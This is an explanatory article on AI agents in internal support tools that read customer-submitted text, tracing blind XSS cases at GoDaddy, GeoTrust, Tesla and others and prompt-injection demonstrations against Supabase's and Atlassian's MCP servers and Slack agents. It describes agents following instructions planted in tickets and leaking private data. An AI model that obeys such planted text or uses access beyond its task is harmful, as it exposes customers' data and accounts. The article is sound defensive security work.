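# AI agents in internal company tools that read customer-submitted content: the record of attacks and how to guard against them

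## Internal tools, injected input and AI agents: the background

An internal tool is software that a company's staff use to see and change customers' accounts, records or systems, such as a support console, moderation queue, refund screen or log viewer. Customers never see these tools but write much of what appears in them, so attackers have long used ordinary form fields to reach a company's internal tools. AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a record search or a refund function, now read the same fields.

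### One ticket, two operators

In an invented example, a customer of an online furniture shop uses the contact form to report that a wardrobe arrived with a cracked door. The form has fields for a name, an order number and a message. When the customer submits it, the web server stores the three values in a database and adds a line to its log that includes some details the customer's browser supplied about itself. The message then appears as a ticket in the support console, which also shows the customer's address and past orders and has buttons for issuing a refund, changing the account's email address and sending a reply.

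Now suppose the message has another paragraph, unrelated to the wardrobe, which asks whoever handles the ticket to include a different customer's address in the reply. Most human employees would find this odd and ignore it. A few might fall for it, but even they would know which words came from the customer and which from the shop.

If an AI agent handles the same ticket, the shop's software combines the shop's instructions for handling complaints, the customer's record and the whole message, including the odd paragraph, into one text for the model to work from. The agent may well just offer a new door. It may also treat the odd paragraph as part of its job, look up the other customer with a search tool it has for good reasons, and include that customer's address in its reply. In that case, no software has malfunctioned, and the shop had allowed every step.

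An operator is whoever works in an internal tool with more power than a customer has, whether an employee or an agent. The difference can be very large. In *Poisoning the Well*, on The Hacker Blog, the security researcher Matthew Bryant recalled support calls with the domain registrar GoDaddy on which representatives could edit account details, transfer domain names and delete an account. Other powers are smaller, such as issuing a discount code. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue one, and now types a prompt. The screens were tedious, but each gave the adviser a chance to notice that something was wrong.

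Bryant also pointed out that a company's main website is seldom the only program that reads its customer database, as the wardrobe ticket illustrates. Log viewers, administrative panels and analytics services often read the same data, so text submitted through the contact form can reach them too. These tools are often less polished than the public site.

### Injection, and who reads the text

In an injection attack, an outsider supplies text as data and a program later carries it out as an instruction. The textbook case is SQL injection, in which text from a web form alters the command that a site sends to its database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces several other well-known classes of flaw to the same confusion of data with instructions.

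What counts as an instruction depends on the reader. Three readers matter for internal tools: the browser, the log-processing program and the language model.

A support console is usually a web page that employees open in a browser. If the console inserts a customer's name into the page without marking it as plain text, and the "name" contains program code, the browser runs that code with the logged-in employee's permissions. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), or blind XSS when the code runs later, in a tool that the sender cannot see.

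Log-processing programs split a log into entries and fields, and some also evaluate certain expressions they find inside a value. This allows log injection, in which a value submitted through a form is read as a separate entry or triggers an operation that nobody at the company requested.

A language model can treat any sentence that reads like an instruction as one. Writing such a sentence takes no special characters or knowledge of programming. The odd paragraph in the wardrobe ticket contains no code, so a browser would display it and a log program would store it without harm. For the same reason, a company that already strips code from its form fields would let the paragraph through.

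Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of this last problem. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches documents, web pages or emails for its model, an attacker with no access to the application can leave instructions in material it is likely to fetch. They used the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which a model follows such instructions while working for someone else. They showed that it worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own, and compared processing untrusted text with a model to running arbitrary code. In customer support, for example, a complaint about a wardrobe could include an instruction for the agent to send a particular person's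 address.

Prompt injection is easily confused with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into saying something its maker has forbidden. Simon Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two dismiss the subject, because they see a rude or reckless answer as the model vendor's embarrassment rather than their own. He uses the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one input. This broader sense is useful for support desks, where direct and indirect injection can be hard to tell apart. A customer who chats with a company's agent is typing to the model, but the agent is using the company's powers, and the company has no reason to let the customer direct them.

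### Whose authority the agent uses

Injection lets an outsider's words steer a program, but how much harm follows depends on what the program can do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and a user could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. To let the compiler keep statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. A user then named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, and because it did, the output overwrote the bills.

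Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all output to the directory, because a user with proper access might have good reason to send it there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added a permission. The problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify which to use for a particular write. Hardy proposes that the user give the compiler the file and the right to write to it as a single item, called a capability. The compiler would then write debugging output on the user's authority alone.

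A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A support agent with access to every account becomes one when it changes the email address on account A because the author of a ticket about account B asked it to. David C thinks the term fits language models better than "injection" does, but amends it to "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a compiler like Tymshare's, but on this view they can only make a model's confusion rarer and limit the damage.

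Willison's lethal trifecta is a narrower test that is quick to apply. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A support agent that searches order histories, reads incoming tickets and emails replies has all three. A designer can often remove one of them from a research assistant or a coding tool without much loss, but a support agent may be unable to do its job without all three.

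The trifecta, however, concerns only data theft. An agent with no way to send anything to an outsider can still refund the wrong person or lock a customer out of an account, so a company that has removed one part of the trifecta still has to deal with Hardy's problem.

### How far companies now use agents

Official surveys show that a minority of firms use AI, though use is much more common among large firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026, compared with 37% of those with at least 250 employees. Use ranged from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted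 by employment. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that the share of businesses with ten or more employees using at least one AI technology almost tripled between autumn 2023 and June 2026.

These figures don't separate agents that issue refunds from employees who use AI to edit a memo. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is slightly more specific. In its survey of April and May 2026, 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous year, up from 6.1% two years earlier. Of those users, 28.2% had virtual agents or chatbots, and the share was 50.5% among users with 100 or more employees. That works out to about 5% of all Canadian businesses and 14% of the larger ones, but it doesn't distinguish a bot that gives opening hours from one that can reset a password. Among the larger businesses,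 30% said cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited their use of AI, compared with 13.4% of businesses overall.

Companies' own statements give more detail about what the agents do, but the companies have an interest in how the agents are seen. In Tutova's *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (2026), Tom Eggemeier, who runs the support-software company Zendesk, says AI agents resolve between 80 and 90% of support interactions for its "most advanced customers". No average is given. Since August 2024, Zendesk has also charged for each automated resolution but not for conversations that pass to a human, so it has a financial reason to talk about its best cases.

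The social media company Meta's support assistant is a clearer example of an agent with real powers. Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that the assistant can reset passwords and change profile and privacy settings for Facebook users. Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in, which is when a company knows least about who is asking.

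In the same announcement, Meta said that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and give more of the work to AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as tools built on large language models. By late June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to a report by the news site Axios cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). People would still make the most serious decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

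Meta says that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives both accounts. Neither account is much help in judging security, because an average error rate on ordinary posts is a poor guide to how the systems handle posts written to steer them.

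There is less evidence on operations, the work of keeping systems running. In the Census working paper, 41% of firms that use AI apply it in IT, a category much broader than reading logs and alerts. Replit, which makes an AI coding platform, has described an arrangement that combines support and engineering, as EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* (2026) reports. Agents gather the technical background to a customer's request, and employees then choose the reply and decide whether to seek a change to the code. Employees keep the power to act, but the model still reads the customer's text, and Greshake and colleagues had already warned that a model that people rely on for information can give them a slanted summary.

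### What might carry over

Companies have more than a decade of experience with hostile text in internal tools, nearly all of it from tools that people operated. Which lessons from that experience also apply to agents?

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying fault in both. David C calls the comparison dangerous. They agree about the fault, but their dispute matters for choosing a remedy. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Attacks peaked around 2010, and after years of breaches and better defaults the flaw is now rare on websites. The remedy for XSS is similar: the page marks customer text as text, and the browser displays it. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, which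 receive instructions and data as one stream. Lessons from these older attacks about fixing the program that reads the text therefore look doubtful for agents. Lessons about controlling what surrounds that program have a better chance of applying, because a company doesn't have to change the model to control the text an agent receives, the permissions on its account and the routes by which data can leave.

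Attacks on agents also differ from blind XSS in that the agent reading the text decides how to use its access. In a blind XSS attack, the browser ran the attacker's code with the authority of the employee's session, and the employee's judgment played no part. Giving the decision to an agent could make attacks harder, since a model, unlike a browser, can decline a suspicious request. It could also make them easier, because one persuasive paragraph may be all an attacker needs.

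## Tracing where customer text goes inside the company

Before a company can control what an agent reads, it has to know where its customers' text ends up. This requires listing every field a customer can fill in and everything inside the company that reads each one. In practice these lists are often incomplete, and blind XSS attacks have largely worked through internal tools that nobody had listed.

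*Blind XSS* (Baldwin, 2012), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, addressed the basic difficulty of finding such readers. A standard XSS test makes a small box pop up in the tester's own browser. If the text runs in an employee's browser instead, the box pops up there, the employee closes it, and the tester learns nothing. Adam Baldwin's toolkit, xss.io, let each planted text send a signal back to the tester. It tracked which texts had run and which had only been fetched by some program. Baldwin's employer, &yet, used the toolkit to show clients how serious their flaws were, according to its announcement *Adam Baldwin will share his xss.io toolkit in his talk at DEFCON* (2012). With a tool like this, a tester could fill in a field and wait for a signal instead of guessing where the text went.

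### GoDaddy and GeoTrust

Matthew Bryant ran a similar service, XSS Hunter, which emailed him a screenshot and a copy of the page whenever one of his planted texts ran. He had noticed that GoDaddy accepted code in a customer's first and last name, so he put his usual test text in both fields and forgot about it. Later he phoned GoDaddy to move a domain to another registrar. The representative had trouble finding the account and blamed the company's systems. During the call, Bryant received two emails because his test text had run in the representative's support console. The text had also garbled the customer record on the page, which explained the trouble finding the account. According to The Hacker Blog, an attacker in Bryant's position could have done anything the representative could do.

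Bryant reported the flaw on December 30, 2015, through GoDaddy's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In February GoDaddy closed the report as a duplicate of one it already had. It added that the bounty covered only the public website and the login site, so the internal console would count as out of scope. GoDaddy did not reject the report on that ground, since the text had entered through the login site. Still, the rule was strange, because most of the possible damage was in the console, and a researcher who strictly followed the rules would have had no reason to look there.

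On April 11, 2016, after several unanswered requests for updates, Bryant gave GoDaddy one more month before he would publish. GoDaddy replied that the problem involved several teams, and by April 27 Bryant could confirm that the name fields no longer accepted his text. SecurityWeek's *Blind XSS Vulnerability Allowed Compromise of GoDaddy Support* notes that GoDaddy took at least four months to fix the flaw, since it had already known about it for an unknown time before his report.

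The same article quotes Robin Wood, an independent security tester, on why ordinary tests miss such flaws. Wood can check for them properly only when a client gives him access to both the public site and the internal system. Otherwise he can only ask the client's staff to watch for odd behaviour in their own tools. A company also may not process data entered on the first of the month until the following month, when the tester has moved on to another job.

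In Bryant's other case, described in The Hacker Blog's *Breaching a CA*, his test text ran somewhere he hadn't expected. He wanted a certificate containing the text so he could find flaws in services that scan the internet and index certificates. He ordered a free trial from GeoTrust, then owned by Symantec, and gave the text as the customer name. GeoTrust was a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to confirm who owns a website. The order was dated June 6, 2016. On July 7, the text ran in GeoTrust's own operations panel, on a page where staff cancelled old orders. According to a warning in the page's code, staff could not cancel orders less than 21 days old, so a tester who watched for only two weeks would probably have seen nothing.

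Symantec confirmed the flaw the next day and, by Bryant's account, handled the report very well. But within days he began getting new emails showing that his text was running on two of Symantec's test servers and in a file on an employee's Windows desktop. The product team was using his original text, which still worked, to study the flaw.

The desktop file was the more alarming of these. The employee had opened it in Firefox, which at the time let a page stored on a computer read other files in the same folder and its subfolders, so a hostile text could have copied the other files on that desktop. The attacker would also have learned that someone had started looking. The emails stopped after Bryant warned Symantec on July 14. Symantec searched its code for similar flaws, then published its advisory on August 31.

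### Fields that don't look like fields

Customer text can reach a support tool from a field that seems unrelated to support. *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* (2019), by the security researcher samwcyo, describes a case that began on a car's touchscreen. Tesla let owners give their cars nicknames, which could be very long and appeared in phone notifications. In April 2019, samwcyo entered a test text as the nickname in case it appeared on an internal site. Nothing happened until June, when a rock cracked the windshield and samwcyo asked for help through Tesla's app. The next day, the test text sent back a report from an internal dashboard that a support agent had opened.

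The dashboard showed the car's speed, charge, tire pressure and whether it was locked. samwcyo suspected from the links on the page that staff could also use it to change a car's configuration, but didn't try. Tesla released a fix the same day and paid $10,000. Even a careful list of the forms on Tesla's website would not have included the car as a source of customer text.

Customers can change some values that they never type. The helpdesk product Deskpro recorded which help pages people viewed, and its dashboard for support agents could list the most popular pages by title. The security company Checkmarx found that an outsider could alter the title the browser reported, and that it would then run as code when a support agent opened the dashboard. According to SC Media's *Deskpro XSS flaws could hijack admin sessions, take over helpdesk agent accounts*, attackers could in some cases have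 used this and related flaws to reset the whole helpdesk and wipe its data.

All of these cases come from people who are good at finding flaws and who chose where to look. Kirchner, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Dancer in the Dark*, attempted a proper count. Their crawler visited about 1.7 million pages on the 100,000 most popular websites and submitted harmless test texts through some 170,000 forms, 954,000 web addresses and 1.9 million headers, the details a browser sends about itself and its request. They waited at least two months for reports and found 20 flaws in the internal systems of 18 websites, ten through headers, nine through addresses and one through a form.

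This doesn't mean that forms are safe. The crawler sent far fewer forms than headers, and it found flaws at similar rates: about 0.6 per 100,000 forms, 0.5 per 100,000 headers and 0.9 per 100,000 addresses. The rate for forms is very rough because it is based on only one flaw. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers may also take more care with forms because they expect trouble there. The total of 18 sites is probably too low. The crawler skipped forms that were too short for its test texts, and a crawler that follows links from a home page would not normally reach account settings like the ones Bryant used at GoDaddy.

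Several of the readers that turned up in this study were security tools, including Splunk, which companies use to search their logs, and NetWitness, which collects security events. Three more reports, which Kirchner and colleagues left out of the total, came from public web tools with no connection to the sites under test: one that explains browser identification strings, one that tidies up XML files and one that decodes web addresses. It seems that someone at a company noticed a strange value in a log hours or days later and, to find out what it was, pasted it into a free website that an inventory of the company's software would never include.

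Criminals have used the same routes. In late 2017, online shops running the Magento software received support tickets from someone offering to redesign their site. Sansec's *Hackers breached Magento through helpdesk* reports that the sender line contained code that ran in the support agent's browser when the ticket was opened and added a program to the shop's pages to intercept payments. The flaw was in a helpdesk extension, and its maker had fixed it that September, according to Security Boulevard's *Hackers Infect Magento Shops With Malware Through Extension Flaw* (2017). *CVE-2017-14321* (2017), an entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 5.4 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 3.5, or "low", on another. A general score like this can't reflect what the person who opens the ticket is allowed to do.

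From early 2020, another group placed orders with Japanese online shops and entered hostile text in the fields for the customer's address or company name. Trend Micro's *Water Pamola Attacked Online Shops Via Malicious Orders* found that the text ran when an administrator opened the order. At least one shop later disclosed a possible leak of customers' card details, which Trend Micro thinks may be connected to the attacks. *Attack Exploiting XSS Vulnerability in E-commerce Websites* (Masubuchi and Tomonaga, 2021) adds that one vulnerable plugin was enough to expose a shop, even if the shop's own code had no flaw.

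The practice has continued. Web App Defender's *Analysis of Blind XSS Tools, Tactics and Procedures* (2025) covers a week of traffic that the internet company Akamai recorded in December 2024. Most of the suspicious-looking traffic was innocent, and much of the rest came from bug hunters, but some came from attackers targeting WordPress sites. Their text was meant to create an administrator account for them when a site's administrator opened a log or page containing it.

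### A chatbot as the source

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) shows that the hostile text can also come from a company's own AI. Researchers at the news site got Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot, to include working web code in its answer to a question about a laptop. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history without checking it. When someone opened the conversation, the code ran in that person's browser and sent out the session cookie, which shows a website that a user is already logged in. If a customer then asked for a human agent, the agent would open the same conversation, and the customer could use the agent's cookie to enter the support platform. The researchers went no further than obtaining the cookies, and Lenovo said that it had fixed the flaw without putting customers at risk.

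A developer could easily miss this because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own system and look like company text. In Lenovo's case, though, the customer had effectively dictated part of the answer. Cybernews recommends treating everything a chatbot writes as potentially hostile, which means that an agent's replies, summaries and notes also belong on a list of customer-writable fields. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025) records a similar flaw in a chatbot called Oct8ne, where the hostile text travelled in a chat transcript that the system emailed.

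The browser flaw in these cases, cross-site scripting (XSS), is old and has a long-standing fix. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its support desk therefore has to repeat its XSS checks on the bot's output, however well the model resists manipulation.

### Encoding at display or filtering at storage

A company can deal with code in a customer's name at two points. With output encoding, the database keeps the name as the customer typed it, and each page that displays it replaces characters with a special meaning to a browser with harmless equivalents. With storage filtering, the company rejects or strips those characters before it saves the name, so no internal tool receives them.

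OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a widely used guide from a web-security foundation, favours encoding text as close as possible to the point where it is displayed. The right encoding depends on where the text will appear. For example, a surname needs different encoding in the visible part of a page than inside a script on that page. Filtering the text when it arrives can't account for this, because its destination isn't yet known. Filters also damage legitimate data. A customer called O'Hara may find a stray backslash in her name, and if that happens often enough, someone in the business will ask for an exception or have the filter turned off.

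OWASP also objects that a filter on one application's incoming requests doesn't catch text that arrives from elsewhere in the company. In the guide's example, the developers of a billing program trust the internal system that supplies customers' addresses. A customer puts hostile text in the address, phones to ask about a bill, and waits for the support representative to open it.

The drawback of encoding is that every tool that displays the text has to do it. Modern web frameworks encode by default, but a company may have dozens of older tools that different teams wrote over many years, and an attack can succeed through any one that doesn't encode. GoDaddy chose to filter instead, and Bryant guesses this was because many of its systems used the same data, so a filter at the point of entry could protect all of them, including any whose owners didn't know about the problem.

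Bryant described this as fixing the root cause. By OWASP's reasoning, the root cause was the console, which would still run any hostile name that reached it by another route or that GoDaddy had saved before the filter existed. Bryant would ideally use both filtering and encoding, which fail in different ways. Filtering helps protect tools that nobody has listed as reading the text, while encoding helps with text that got past the filter or never went through it.

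Only part of this applies to AI agents. Neither encoding nor filtering for code stops an instruction in plain words, but filtering by format still works. If a phone-number field accepts only digits and an order number has to match a real order, neither can contain an instruction in words. A 40-character limit on a name field leaves an attacker much less room than Tesla's very long nicknames did, though a short command would still fit. Format rules won't help with the message in a ticket, because it has to accept anything a customer might write.

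### A worked list

Suppose the online furniture shop from the cracked wardrobe door example has 12 fields that a customer can write to: name, company name, email address, phone number, delivery address, delivery note, ticket subject, ticket message, the name of an attached file, product review, and two values that the browser supplies, its description of itself and the address of the page the customer came from. Suppose it also has five internal readers: the support console, the refund screen, the queue for checking reviews, the sales dashboard and the log viewer. Any field might appear in any reader, so there are 12 × 5 = 60 pairs to check.

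Most of the pairs will be empty, but the shop can't tell which ones from its forms. PortSwigger's *Stored XSS*, a guide from a company that makes web-testing software, gives the example of a display name that appears in an obscure audit log. The guide describes testing every pair as impractical in an application with more than a few pages. It recommends going field by field, submitting a distinctive value in each and watching for where it appears. The shop would place one test order and one test ticket with 12 different made-up words in them, then search its internal tools for each word. Kirchner and colleagues did much the same when they gave every test text its own 12-character code.

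The shop has an advantage over outside researchers, because it can search its own databases, exports and mailboxes directly. It should search more than once. After a day the words will have reached the log viewer, but a month-end report or a page of stale orders like GeoTrust's will take longer. For each field, the result might look like this:

| Reader | Where the company name appears | What someone who controlled this reader could do |
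|---|---|---|
| Support console | Beside each ticket | Change accounts, send replies |
| Refund screen | On the invoice | Issue refunds |
| Review queue | Not found after 30 days | Publish or delete reviews |
| Sales dashboard | In the list of largest customers | See sales figures |
| Log viewer | In entries for failed orders | See technical records |
| AI agent | In the customer record that comes with each ticket | Use every tool the agent has |

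An AI agent that reads all 12 fields adds 12 pairs, for a total of 72. That is only a fifth more checking, but the shop can't tick off the new pairs the way it can the others. Once the refund screen encodes the company name correctly, that pair needs no further checking until someone changes the screen. For the agent, the shop can only establish that the company name reaches the model and try to limit the consequences.

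The agent also connects paths that used to be separate. If product reviews never appear on the refund screen, a hostile review can't affect refunds, however carelessly the screen was programmed. An agent that reads reviews and can issue refunds creates a path from one to the other. The agent's own notes are now a field too, so the shop has 13 fields. It has six readers, counting the agent's rereading of its old notes, which makes 78 pairs.

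The company can shorten the list by giving the agent less to read. An agent that handles complaints about wardrobes rarely needs the browser's description of itself or the page the customer came from, so dropping those two fields removes two pairs with little effect on its work. Software that gives the agent a customer's entire record because that was easiest to program leaves the list longer than necessary.

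### When an agent is the reader

The delays in the older cases varied widely. In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, the median was about six hours and the longest was ten days. Bryant's GeoTrust order took a month, and the Tesla nickname took about two months. The delays probably differed because staff look at monitoring tools every day but open a particular customer's record only when something goes wrong.

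An agent could read every new ticket within seconds of its arrival. If it also searches old tickets for similar complaints, it may read text submitted years before the company deployed the agent. A launch test that uses only new tickets would miss this. When the agent does something strange, the cause may not be in that day's messages, so the company should record every item the agent retrieved for a task as well as the ticket that started it.

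Attackers used to be at a disadvantage when they couldn't see an internal tool. Code that runs in one part of a web page may do nothing in another, and a failed attempt gave no clue about why. Kirchner and colleagues needed seven test texts to cover the places where a value might land. An instruction in ordinary English depends much less on its surroundings, because a model can read it in a name, a delivery note or a log entry. With a chat agent, the attacker can also read the replies and adjust. An attacker may still not know which tools the agent has, but a company should expect less protection from secrecy than before.

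Internal software tends to get less scrutiny than a public website, as GoDaddy's bounty rules showed. Kirchner and colleagues observe that a company may not consider such systems at all when it thinks about threats. An agent can be overlooked in the same way, because the team that tests the public site may regard it as an internal tool while the team that runs the support desk regards it as the vendor's product. To meet Wood's condition for a proper test, whoever tests the agent needs to be able to write in the customer's fields and see what the agent read and did. The bug bounty should cover the agent and the tools behind it, so that an outsider who finds a problem by accident, as Bryant did during a phone call, has somewhere to report it.

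Finally, staff who investigate a suspicious ticket can trigger the attack again. At Symantec they did this by opening the text in a browser, and the people in the study by Kirchner and colleagues apparently did it by pasting the text into a stranger's website. Staff today might paste the ticket into an AI assistant and ask what it means. If that assistant can read the engineer's email or change code, it may follow the ticket's instructions, with more access than the support agent had. A plain-text editor is usually enough for reading a ticket. If the text is long or in a foreign language, a model without tools or access to company records can summarise it, though an engineer should treat the summary with some suspicion too.

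## Limiting what the agent's account can do

Hostile text in a ticket, nickname or log entry can't make an agent do more damage than its account permits. Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its job requires. Companies often ignored this principle long before they had agents, and three breaches of support tools show the damage that resulted. The attackers in all three used stolen logins rather than planted text, but hijacking an agent gives an outsider much the same access.

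### What a captured account has been worth

In July 2020, callers posing as Twitter's IT help desk persuaded employees to enter their passwords on a fake login page. Four employees gave up their logins, according to Cooley (2020) in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*. Twitter said in *An update on our security incident* (2020) that some of the first victims had no access to account tools, but their logins still let the attackers explore the company's internal systems and work out whom to target next.

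The attackers eventually reached tools that could start a password reset on a user's account. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. Barack Obama and Elon Musk were among the victims. Tweets promising to double any bitcoin that followers sent brought in about $118,000.

New York's financial regulator investigated the attack because it oversees several of the cryptocurrency companies whose accounts were taken. According to IT World Canada, it found that more than 1,000 employees had access to the internal tools, for jobs ranging from account maintenance to content review. Twitter said access was strictly limited and granted only for valid business reasons. Both may be true, because a thousand people can each have a valid reason to open some accounts. But the regulator said the tools could be used to take over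 any account, so the total of 130 reflects the attackers' choices, not a limit in the tools. Twitter later cut the number of employees with access, although this slowed some of their work.

In March 2020, a GoDaddy support employee fell for a phishing message, and the attacker could then view and change customer records. Visitors to escrow.com, which brokers online transactions, saw a crude message instead of the home page for about two hours (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). GoDaddy found five other customers "potentially" affected.

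A note in escrow.com's record at GoDaddy may have kept the attack from doing more damage. It told staff to phone a certain number before making certain key changes. The attacker read the note and called, apparently expecting to reach someone at GoDaddy, but instead reached escrow.com's general manager, who kept the attacker talking for more than an hour. The security journalist Brian Krebs thinks the attacker wanted to go further, perhaps by moving the domain to another company, and that the note prevented it. Reading the note didn't help the attacker, because the approval had to come from someone outside GoDaddy. However, the redirect had gone through without a call.

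In 2023, an intruder got into a service account at Okta, which sells login systems to companies. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, and this one could view and update support cases. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, explains that an employee had saved the account's password in a personal Google account, which the intruder had probably broken into. Between September 28 and October 17, the intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which do the same job as the session cookies in the Lenovo case. The intruder used the tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Okta had more than 18,000 customers, and KrebsOnSecurity (2023) later reported that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support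 system.

The intruder needed only permission to view support cases, because some of the files in them could be used to get into other systems. Okta's staff investigated for 14 days without noticing the downloads. They had searched the log for files opened from within a case, but the intruder had opened them from a separate Files tab.

### Agents with more access than the job required

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis set up a demonstration on Supabase, a database service, in which the coding assistant Cursor read support tickets for a developer. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes each party's permissions. Customers could only create their own tickets and messages. Human support agents could read and answer tickets but couldn't open the sensitive tables. Cursor could run any command on any table, and its role was exempt from row-level security, Supabase's rules for which rows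 each role can see.

Cursor reached the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, one of them contained planted instructions that could make the assistant copy a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. Willison points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one connection provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A human support agent who followed the same instructions couldn't have leaked the table, but the assistant had the access of the developer who asked for the tickets.

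Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It disputed that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, which it said remains fully enforced, but granted that the server in the demonstration had run with higher privileges. Row-level security exempts the privileged role by design, so the distinction matters little to a customer whose data leaks. Supabase also said no customer had reported a leak through MCP. On Hacker News, one of its engineers complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's process for reporting flaws or answered its messages.

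Supabase's early fixes mostly changed what the model read. Its server began to wrap query results in a warning against following instructions inside them, and the engineer reported that the published attacks then stopped working, even on weaker models. By September 2025, Supabase said such measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records of real customers. That is reasonable for a developer testing an app, but a support desk can't follow it.

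Narrower permissions took longer. Supabase offered a read-only mode and a way to restrict an agent to one project, but users had to turn them on. According to Supabase's setup instructions in July 2026, an MCP server without the project setting could reach every project in the account. Until August 2026, a personal access token, a key that programs use to connect, could do anything its owner could. Supabase (2026) then began to introduce tokens with limited permissions, but these didn't yet work with the MCP server.

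By December 2026, Supabase users could limit what a personal access token allows. According to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, an agent that connects with a limited token can call only the tools that the token's permissions unlock. Users can still create a full-access token, which also covers projects they start later. The listed permissions apply to whole resources, such as a project's database, so a company that wants to limit an agent to one customer's rows has to build that limit inside the database.

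Researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on Jira Service Management, a ticketing product from Atlassian. In *Cato CTRL Threat Research* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), an outsider submits a ticket, and a support engineer asks a model connected to Atlassian's MCP server to process it. The model follows the ticket's instructions with the engineer's permissions and writes internal data back into the ticket. The attack doesn't need an exempt role, because the engineer's permissions already give the model far more access than one ticket requires.

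In a note responding to the wider concern, Atlassian said that using such AI connections is the customer's own choice, and suggested minimal access, human review of changes, and logging. Willison, commenting on *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, found it hard to see what Atlassian could fix, because its server, like Supabase's, combines all three parts of the trifecta.

### Whose permissions the agent should use

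A company can give an agent its own service account, which has the same permissions no matter who makes a request, or it can have the agent use the permissions of the employee who made the request.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at DEF CON 34, describes a month of authorised attacks on two agents that employees used through the chat program Slack. One handled IT and security questions and the other helped developers. The agents acted through over-privileged service accounts instead of with the requester's permissions. This made them "confused deputies", meaning that anyone who could message them could use them to do things that person had no permission to do. In threads with several participants, an agent leaked Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. Access to GitHub, where developers store code, continued after someone had disconnected it.

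Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues for giving Claude Tag, an agent that works in shared Slack channels, its own account rather than a user's. The agent may act long after the person who asked has logged off, and when an engineer and a product manager are both directing it, neither person's permissions are obviously the right ones. A separate account also keeps people in a shared channel from reaching someone's private documents through the agent, and it lets an administrator shut off all of the agent's access at once. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member who can't open some code directly may be able to ask the agent to read it.

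Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) advises companies to review channel membership together with the agent's permissions, and to use borrowed permissions where the work allows it. Anthropic plans an optional check that would let the agent act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it.

This debate assumes that the person asking is an employee. At a support desk it is usually a customer, and an agent with the support employee's permissions can reach every customer record that the employee can. That was the problem in the Atlassian demonstration. Anthropic's planned check would suit a support desk if the company treated the customer as the requester. The agent could then take an action only if the company allows its agents to take it and the customer who sent the ticket is entitled to ask for it. It could look up that customer's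 orders but not anyone else's.

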